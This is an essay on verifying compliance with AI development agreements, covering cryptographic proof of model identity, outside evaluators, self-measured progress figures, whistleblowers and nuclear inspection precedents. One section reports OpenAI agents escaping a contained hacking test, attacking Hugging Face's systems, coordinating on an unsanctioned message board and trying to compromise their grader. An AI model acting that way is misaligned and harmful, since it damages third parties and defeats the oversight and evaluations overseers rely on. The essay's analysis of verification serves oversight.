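Evaluators of AI models can't normally confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible solution from Anthropic and several partners. The company first commits to a model's exact weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then produce a cryptographic proof that this model generated a particular reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces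 of words), checking the proof takes about 17 seconds.

Producing the proofs takes much more computation, about 72 times as much per chip as ordinary use. An auditor might therefore ask for proofs of only one reply in 10,000, chosen at random afterwards, which would add less than 1% to the total computation. The tool is still a prototype, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the published protocol, the formal version and the running code all match, so someone has to check that by hand. Proof that customers get the declared model also wouldn't show whether the company is training another one.

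Relying on a single trusted evaluator is risky. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to "METR's monopoly on trust". METR is the American non-profit that Amodei suggested as an embedded evaluator. If it audited every leading company, a flaw in its methods or a reluctance to offend companies whose cooperation it needs could affect all the reports at once. The AI Futures Project would instead have several outside assessors estimate each company's risk and average the results. It expects companies to pressure the assessors, and several should be harder to influence than one.

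More access may not be enough if AI systems do most of the research. Leicht worries that even embedded evaluators may be unable to tell whether rapid AI-run development is safe. They could use AI tools to read the logs, but they would then need reason to trust those tools, ideally from a source other than the company under audit.

### The Hugging Face investigations

An attack in July 2026 shows what outside investigators can add to a company's account. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

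Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even if OpenAI had wanted to conceal the incident, it could not have erased the evidence on Hugging Face's servers, though it might have concealed its own role, at least for a while.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own reports the same day. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and judged that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

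OpenAI's admission, like most confessions, was believable even without the outside reports. But the company had reason to play down the scale of the failure or choose a flattering explanation, so the outside reports are most useful on the failure's scale and cause.

The three reports were not completely independent, since METR presumably needed OpenAI's records to find out what the agents had written to each other. Missing records could have caused errors in all three. Hugging Face's records offered a separate check on the attack itself. The findings on the agents' reasoning probably depend more on OpenAI's logs, although it would have been difficult to forge tens of thousands of messages convincingly.

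### Figures that companies measure themselves

Anthropic's index of automated research has had no comparable check. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic defined the measure, supplied the evidence and, as it disclosed, used its own models to make the ratings.

The rise may still be real. If the models overrate the work by a constant factor, both figures will be too high, but the trend will remain. A change in how the models rate the work, or in what the company records, could produce a false trend. An outside group could test for this by having people and other companies' models rate a random sample of the same work without knowing which month it came from.

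According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published another self-measured figure, the perplexity of its base models over time, and suggested using it to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next tokens. The score depends on the text used, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement without access to the models.

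A limit based on perplexity would also give OpenAI a reason to report slower progress, perhaps by leaving out its best model or choosing a harder text. An evaluator could choose the text in secret and run the test itself, but it would still not know whether OpenAI had shown it every model.

METR has also published a report on how fast AI is accelerating AI research. Zvi observed in *AI #194* that many readers changed their forecasts sharply in response, though he thought some had changed them too much. METR has less to gain than an AI company from a flattering figure. But if it relied on data from the companies, the independent part of the report would mainly be the analysis.

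### What insiders can reveal

An insider can tell the Verifier about work that appears in no log. In the earlier example of a whistleblower programme, insiders reported 40% of violators and falsely reported 2% of compliant parties. A report is then 20 times as likely for a violator as for a compliant party, so it raises a 10% chance of a violation to 69%. If nobody comes forward, the chance falls only to 6.4%.

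At 69%, the Verifier should investigate before accusing anyone. An informant may hold a grudge, want a reward or have misunderstood a legitimate project. Someone who risks a career to speak is more likely to be sincere, but can still be wrong. The most useful reports contain something others can check, such as an address. If inspectors find undeclared chips there, the Verifier no longer has to rely on the informant's honesty.

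Many people at AI companies seem willing to press for restraint. Over 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July asking for tools to pace AI development, according to the AI Futures Project. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than exposing an employer's secret alone, and Baker and colleagues point out that AI companies have sometimes suppressed whistleblowers. They suggest programmes that accept narrow, non-public reports, which would let staff disclose a violation without publishing the company's technical secrets.

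Interviews can uncover a violation that nobody volunteers to report. An accomplice who would never report it may still have to lie convincingly when an inspector asks about it, and the inspector can compare several people's answers. If each accomplice has a 5% chance of giving the secret away in an interview, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 accomplices interviewed will do so.

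Honest people also contradict each other. If each innocent employee has a 3% chance of saying something that looks suspicious, 20 interviews will produce at least one false lead 46% of the time, so an inconsistency is a reason to check the records. The Verifier should also choose whom to interview and speak to them alone. Otherwise the Prover could send 20 people who know nothing, or have a supervisor listen. Baker and colleagues mention that improved lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

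The AI Futures Project thinks protected whistleblowers and interviews might be enough to verify how American companies allocate their computing power if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access. The idea seems plausible in a country where an engineer can hire a lawyer, talk to a journalist and find another job. Relying on it would be much riskier where the government itself is the violator and can threaten an engineer's family.

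### How long 200 people can keep a secret

Silence is stronger evidence when many people would have to know about a violation. If each of n insiders has a chance p of revealing the secret in a year, and they decide independently, then

Chance that the secret lasts a year = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 insiders has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that none of them talks is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, over one year and under 2% over two. But if the secret has to last only three months, about as long as the first state's forbidden run, the chance is 60%. Building a hidden fleet beforehand would give insiders more time to talk.

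The 1% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three secrets that eventually came out: the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors withheld treatment from men with syphilis; and flawed forensic science at the FBI. For each, he used the number of people who might have known and the years before exposure to calculate the value of p that would give an even chance of exposure by then. His estimates ranged from about 0.0004% to 0.0245% per person per year.

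| Yearly chance that each person talks | 20 insiders | 200 insiders | 2,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Each percentage is the chance that the secret lasts a year. Suppose again that a compliant party avoids false reports 98% of the time and that the starting chance of a violation is 10%. If p is 1%, a year of silence from 200 potential insiders lowers the chance of a violation to 1.5%. At Grimes's highest estimate of p, the same silence lowers it only to 9.7%.

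Grimes's estimates of p may be too low or too high for an AI agreement. He counted about 30,000 people for the NSA case, roughly its whole staff, although far fewer must have known about the programme. Overcounting makes his estimate of p too low. But he could use only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would lower p. None of his cases had a programme that protected and rewarded people for reporting to a foreign Verifier. Such a programme should raise p. The earlier assumption that a whistleblower programme misses 60% of violators corresponds to a p of about 0.26% for 200 insiders, between his estimates and the 1%.

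Insiders also don't decide independently whether to talk, because the violator can choose loyal people and frighten the rest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has silenced everyone, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of talking in a year. Each person's average chance of talking is still 1%, but the chance that the secret lasts a year rises from 13% to 51%. Adding more insiders would hardly help, just as adding sensors from the bribed supplier did not.

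AI agents may also reduce the number of insiders. If agents replaced 180 of the 200 people, the remaining 20 would have an 82% chance of keeping the secret for a year, even if p stayed at 1%. Agents can leave detailed records, such as the message board in the Hugging Face incident, but the Prover would normally control them. An auditor with access to these records might learn more from them than from any interview, but they wouldn't help a foreign Verifier who couldn't see them.

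AI agents can't yet replace everyone a hidden data centre needs. Electricians, builders and delivery drivers may know that a building is full of AI chips without knowing what the chips compute. A whistleblower programme that also reached these workers would have more potential informants, including some the violator never thought to screen.

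## What nuclear inspections show about independent evidence and its price

Nuclear agreements have tested sensors, auditors and informants against states determined to cheat, which no AI agreement has yet done. Inspectors have been checking governments' declarations about nuclear material for more than fifty years, and a few of those declarations turned out to be false.

### North Korea's hundred grams

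Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. To use it in a bomb, a state has to dissolve the used fuel rods and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves a lot of radioactive waste. In May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that its plant at Yongbyon had done this only once, in the spring of 1990. It said the plant had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged rods, which is far too little for a bomb.

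Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste and the residue inside the plant's glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes how the results contradicted North Korea's declaration.

Newly purified plutonium contains almost no americium-241. The americium builds up afterwards as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years. After one year there are roughly 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of the remaining plutonium-241, after two years 10, and after three years 16. The amount of americium therefore shows when the plutonium was purified. The residue in the glove boxes pointed to three purification campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

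The plutonium and the waste also contained different shares of plutonium-240. That share depends on how the fuel was used in the reactor, so it should have matched if both came from the same rods. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which implied that it had produced more plutonium.

Hans Blix, who led the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be more waste corresponding to the declared plutonium, and more plutonium corresponding to the declared waste.

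North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. This might have explained the waste's odd composition, but not the glove box measurements. To defend its figure of 100 grams, North Korea needed a single explanation consistent with the age of the residue, the composition of the waste and the history of the fuel, and it never gave one that satisfied the inspectors.

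These results were not fully independent, because they all came from samples taken in one plant. The IAEA reduced the risk of laboratory error by using laboratories in Europe and the United States as well as its own in Austria. But the best corroboration came from American satellites, whose evidence did not depend on the samples.

Satellite photographs taken over many years showed what looked like two nuclear waste stores near the plant. One had the same pattern of round and square holes as the waste sites that came with Soviet research reactors, until someone buried it and planted trees and shrubs on top. The other was a two-storey building, with trenches that suggested pipes from the plant, until someone piled soil around the lower storey. Two IAEA officials who visited in September 1992 saw only a one-storey building with military equipment in it. The landscaping fooled them, but the United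 States already had photographs taken before it was done.

Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Albright reports that North Korea may have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, which would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres of waste. The upper figure is about the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. Hiding a data centre poses a similar problem, since its cooling equipment is harder to conceal than its chips.

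The samples showed that undeclared plutonium probably existed, but still not whether there were grams or kilograms of it. If the extra fuel had come from a small research reactor, the total might have been only a few tens of grams more than declared. The photographs showed where the waste might be but could not identify it. Samples from the two sites could have settled the matter, but North Korea refused to allow them. Albright also warns that the estimates of several kilograms may be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who underestimated the stockpile.

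### What Iraq kept off the list

North Korea's false figure concerned a plant that inspectors could enter, but Iraq kept most of its nuclear weapons programme out of their reach. Thome (1992) recalls that before 1991 the IAEA knew only what its inspectors saw on their twice-yearly visits to declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, writes that the secret programme went undetected for a decade, and that Iraq did much of the work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself. Clean inspections of the declared buildings therefore gave almost no information about the programme, just as a clean power reading at a declared data centre gives none about a hidden one.

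After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, still omitted its uranium enrichment plants and its weapons sites, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors wiped surfaces with cotton cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002) explains that the cloths held uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared. Some of it was so depleted that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method no one was known to still use. Further samples and inspections led Iraq to admit to the programme.

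Iraq had tried to clean its enrichment plants before the inspectors came. Cleaning a plant thoroughly enough is very difficult because laboratories can analyse plutonium particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. Swipe samples are a good example of a costly signal because a compliant state just lets an inspector wipe a table, while a violator has to remove almost every speck of dust from a factory.

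The IAEA made this kind of sampling a regular inspection measure in 1996. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state declares more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that inspectors may use this access to check that there is no undeclared material or to resolve a question about the declaration. But the protocol also protects the host state by barring the agency from checking the extra information "mechanistically or systematically", according to the wording reproduced in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*.

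The laboratories have procedures that an AI Verifier could copy. Inspectors take several swipes in the same place so that different laboratories can measure them in parallel. The IAEA also mixes in clean cloths and cloths with a known amount of nuclear material, without telling the laboratories which they are. Finding uranium on a clean cloth is a false alarm, and finding none on a treated cloth is a miss. The agency can therefore measure error rates that an AI Verifier would currently have to guess. The test covers only the laboratory work, so it doesn't show how often inspectors swipe the wrong building.

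Even with these powers, it is hard to confirm that nothing is hidden. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only for declared material.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure by the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the Additional Protocol, although weaker predecessors repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This is encouraging, but the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Even a system that catches only 37% of violators would catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered.

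### Four sources and one informant

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and stayed away for almost four years. Baute writes that satellite images could not show whether Iraq had resumed nuclear work, and that human sources were a worse problem because anyone could embellish or invent a story that nobody could check on the ground.

In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, citing four human sources who seemed to confirm each other. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that virtually all the American intelligence on these factories had come from one of the four, an informant code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American military intelligence had labelled another of the four a fabricator before the speech.

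The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger had a similar weakness. American agencies had received several reports of a deal from a foreign intelligence service that turned out to rest on forged documents. When the IAEA finally obtained the documents, it compared them with genuine records and soon established that they were fake. The British government maintained that it had separate intelligence on the matter.

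This is the same shared failure as in the sensor example, with an informant in place of the bribed supplier. It is particularly likely in intelligence work because agencies hide their sources' identities, even from each other. German intelligence handled Curveball, and the CIA could not question him itself until 2004. An analyst may therefore be unable to tell that two secret reports come from the same person. Before counting several governments' intelligence reports as separate, an AI Verifier could ask the governments to let one trusted official compare their sources without naming them to anyone else.

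By 7 March 2003, IAEA inspectors had gathered their own evidence from 218 inspections at 141 sites in Iraq, and had found that industrial capacity at most of them had badly deteriorated. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that there was no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, though he wanted more time. Baute notes that the American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict this. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office, so he had an interest in defending its work, but the facts support him. The inspectors' failure to find a programme was strong evidence against one because they could go anywhere, unlike their colleagues in the 1980s.

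### Listening for nuclear tests

Inspectors in Iraq needed access to the country, but a nuclear explosion can be detected from much further away because it shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas that wind carries across borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates, with about 300 stations of four kinds around the world.

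| Station | What it can detect | What it cannot settle by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | The time, place and size of a shock in the ground | Whether an explosion was nuclear |
| Underwater sound | Explosions in or near the sea | Most of what happens far inland |
| Infrasound | Very deep sound from blasts in the air or near the surface | Whether a blast was nuclear |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | Exactly where and when they escaped |

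Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations registered North Korea's nuclear test on 12 February 2013. Analysts could use the seismic readings to locate the event within hours and tell that it was an explosion, not an earthquake. But a very large chemical explosion could have produced a similar signal.

The missing evidence arrived 55 days later, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, detected two radioactive forms of xenon gas. They decay at different speeds, so their ratio shows roughly when they formed, and the measured ratio fitted a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier. Wind models showed that the gas could have come from the test site. Xenon alone would have been weak evidence, since reactors and medical isotope factories also release it. It was persuasive because its age and likely origin matched an explosion that the seismic stations had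 already recorded.

Seismic and xenon monitoring fail for different reasons. Rock can trap the gas from an underground nuclear test, but it doesn't stop the seismic waves. After North Korea's 2009 test, the monitoring network detected the shock but no xenon.

North Korea had announced the 2013 test, so nobody seriously doubted it before the xenon was detected. But its announcements are not always reliable. In January 2016 it said it had tested a hydrogen bomb, but the seismic shock was about the same size as in 2013, and most outside experts doubted the claim. Independent measurements can therefore expose a state that exaggerates its weapons as well as one that hides them.

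### What inspections cost an honest state

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union nearly agreed to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not yet reliably tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each visit would have reassured the Americans, but it would also have given them a chance to spy.

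Suppose seismologists could not identify 50 tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would reach the right one 6% of the time with three visits and 14% of the time with seven. If better instruments outside the Soviet Union had narrowed the list to 10 tremors, three visits would have had a 30% chance of success. The instruments would then have helped the Americans more than the four extra visits, without reducing Soviet secrecy.

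The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict explains why arms control is so rare, according to War on the Rocks. A state will not sign an agreement unless it can see enough to know whether its rival is complying. But the same access can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the Verifier needs more access than the Prover can safely give, they will not agree, even if both would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

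The cost of showing compliance includes the secrecy a compliant state loses. In the earlier signalling example, being believed was worth $10 billion to a compliant state, and sending a clean meter reading cost it $10 million. If the meter also exposed military secrets worth $12 billion, an honest state would refuse it, as a violator would.

Such fears can be justified. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Even inspectors who had no part in the eavesdropping would have found it harder to persuade other governments to admit them.

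The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the overlap between military and civilian uses affects arms control. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, it compares missile silos, which satellites can recognise, with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons inside a commercial plant full of trade secrets. An AI data centre falls between the two. It is large and easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed under its limit could also learn how quickly the state can bring its computing power into use, and which sites support its armed forces.

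In his War on the Rocks article, Mark Daley fears a vicious circle. A state that worries about spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then demand more access, and the first state worries more. Better AI tools could speed this up, because they may extract secrets even from data that the Verifier stored years ago.

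In the test-ban debate, opponents of a ban seized on the fact that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock and the construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and concluded that a ban could not be verified, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and keep the radiation inside. Daley proposes that rival states test evasion methods together, under rules agreed in advance, so that neither side can invent a new technical objection whenever a deal seems near.

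A narrower request can also reduce how much a state has to reveal. When North Korea objected that the building at Yongbyon was military, the IAEA said it wanted to know only what the spaces under the floor were for, and offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets. Inspectors would still have remembered whatever else they saw. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that AI verification could avoid this problem because computer code, unlike a human inspector, can be designed to pass on only the agreed result, though he too doubts that current versions would withstand a serious attack by a great power. Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring could provide evidence and still protect secrets from a state trying to extract both.

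### From a question to an accusation

Blix told the Security Council that errors in nuclear declarations were common and that inspectors normally resolved them by looking more closely. So when North Korea's figures were inconsistent, the IAEA began by asking questions. The dates below come from the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) and Blix's briefing.

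| Date | What the IAEA did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From July 1992 | Asked for explanations and records, and took more samples | Major inconsistencies remained |
| September 1992 | Visited two suspected waste sites informally | It cleared one, but saw only the visible storey of the other |
| November 1992 to January 1993 | Held talks in Vienna and Pyongyang | North Korea gave no access for samples |
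| 9 February 1993 | Formally requested a special inspection of two sites | North Korea refused |
| 25 February 1993 | Its board called access "essential and urgent" | North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1 April 1993 | Its board found non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council | The sites stayed closed |

North Korea had more to lose by resisting each successive step. An honest state would have had several chances to clear up a mistake before anyone accused it, and the IAEA did drop its suspicion of one of the sites it visited in September.

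North Korea also objected that the IAEA was using information from a third party, meaning American intelligence. The agency answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the images. The samples put the agency in a much stronger position, because a rival's photographs are harder for a government to dismiss as propaganda when they fit measurements of its own waste.

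The board found that North Korea had broken its duty to cooperate and that the agency could not confirm that no material had gone to weapons, but it never found that the country had built a bomb. An AI agreement could make the same distinction. The Verifier could then act without proving that a forbidden model existed, as long as it could show that the Prover had refused an inspection that the agreement required it to accept.

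The delay gave North Korea time to destroy other evidence. In 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor, whose fuel rods could have shown whether the country had secretly replaced earlier fuel. The IAEA needed rods from known positions, but North Korea refused to let it select them and emptied the reactor much faster than expected. North Korea instead offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the reactor a rod had come from. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) stated that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

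A more recent case, in Iran, also moved slowly. The IAEA visited three undeclared locations there in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. It was still seeking a satisfactory explanation in 2025. The agency's board requested a full assessment, which the IAEA provided in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025.

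In North Korea, nine months passed between the first inconsistencies and the referral to the Security Council. AI inspectors would have to act faster, because the first state in the earlier example would need just over three months to train its forbidden model on 30,000 chips. An agreement would therefore have to set deadlines for each step in advance, and perhaps require the Prover to pause the disputed chips while it answers questions. Pausing after a false alarm would be expensive for an honest company, which is another reason to require two independent alarms before ordering a pause.

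### How far chips resemble plutonium

The nuclear comparison is strongest for physical counting. Like plutonium, advanced AI chips are scarce and made in very few facilities, so a Verifier can try to track them from the factory. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because a violation would involve a larger share of the stock. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a large separation plant can produce 8 tonnes a year, so inspectors there may have to notice the loss of one part in a thousand. The first state, by contrast, would have to divert 30% of its declared chips. This advantage shrinks as training requires fewer chips.

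Plutonium carries a record of its past, as the americium in North Korea's glove boxes showed. A chip keeps no comparable trace of what it computed. Unless somebody recorded its power use or network traffic at the time, an inspector who arrives later will find only a working chip. AI verification therefore depends much more than nuclear verification does on monitoring that is in place before a violation starts.

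Software is also easy to copy. Inspectors in Iraq could destroy the enrichment equipment and remove the material for a bomb. Inspectors who found a forbidden AI model could erase the copies they knew about, but they could never be sure there were no others. Detecting a violation after the fact is therefore less useful for AI. North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006, 14 years after its declaration first came into question, whereas a state could use a finished model almost at once.

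Baker, who later co-wrote the RAND framework, is cautiously optimistic. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the main obstacles to AI verification would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, for example, so asking them to disclose the location of their data centres need not be an impossible demand. He roughly estimates that inspecting chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He also notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, which is a reason to start with a limited system for AI that governments can expand.

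His optimism depends on methods for inspecting chips securely and privately, which do not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. He also concedes that governments may accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons while they consider AI less urgent. Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon drove the inspection reforms of the 1990s, but a similar failure in AI verification might come too late for reforms to help.

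Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons object to different parts of it. NIPP, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology that whole economies compete over. This is a serious objection to a treaty on AI in general, but it has less force against a limit on very large training runs, because the chips they need can be counted.

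Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts identifying a missile with confirming how an AI model will behave. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring other parts. No measurement of a chip or a file shows what an AI model will do, so counting methods suit limits on training better than limits on behaviour.

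Daley accepts the comparison as a source of methods but not as a guide to what states will want. Some nuclear agreements rested on the knowledge that neither side could win a nuclear war. If governments come to believe that the first to build a far more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage, the leader will have little reason to accept monitoring, however good it is. Daley still thinks it is sensible to monitor large training runs for now. But a cap on training can become outdated as algorithms improve and as finished models gain new abilities by using more computation to answer each question, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed far more slowly.

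*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a similar split between those who find the nuclear analogy useful and those who think it distracts from what is new about AI. The two views are compatible when applied to verification. We can learn from the nuclear cases how to combine different kinds of evidence and handle a suspicion, but they are poor evidence about whether or how quickly rival governments will agree to do so for AI.

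The pace of nuclear verification work may be the hardest thing to transfer to AI. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test-ban network, well before governments agreed on a treaty. Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies could begin the same kind of joint testing for AI now, in short cycles that they revise as the technology changes.
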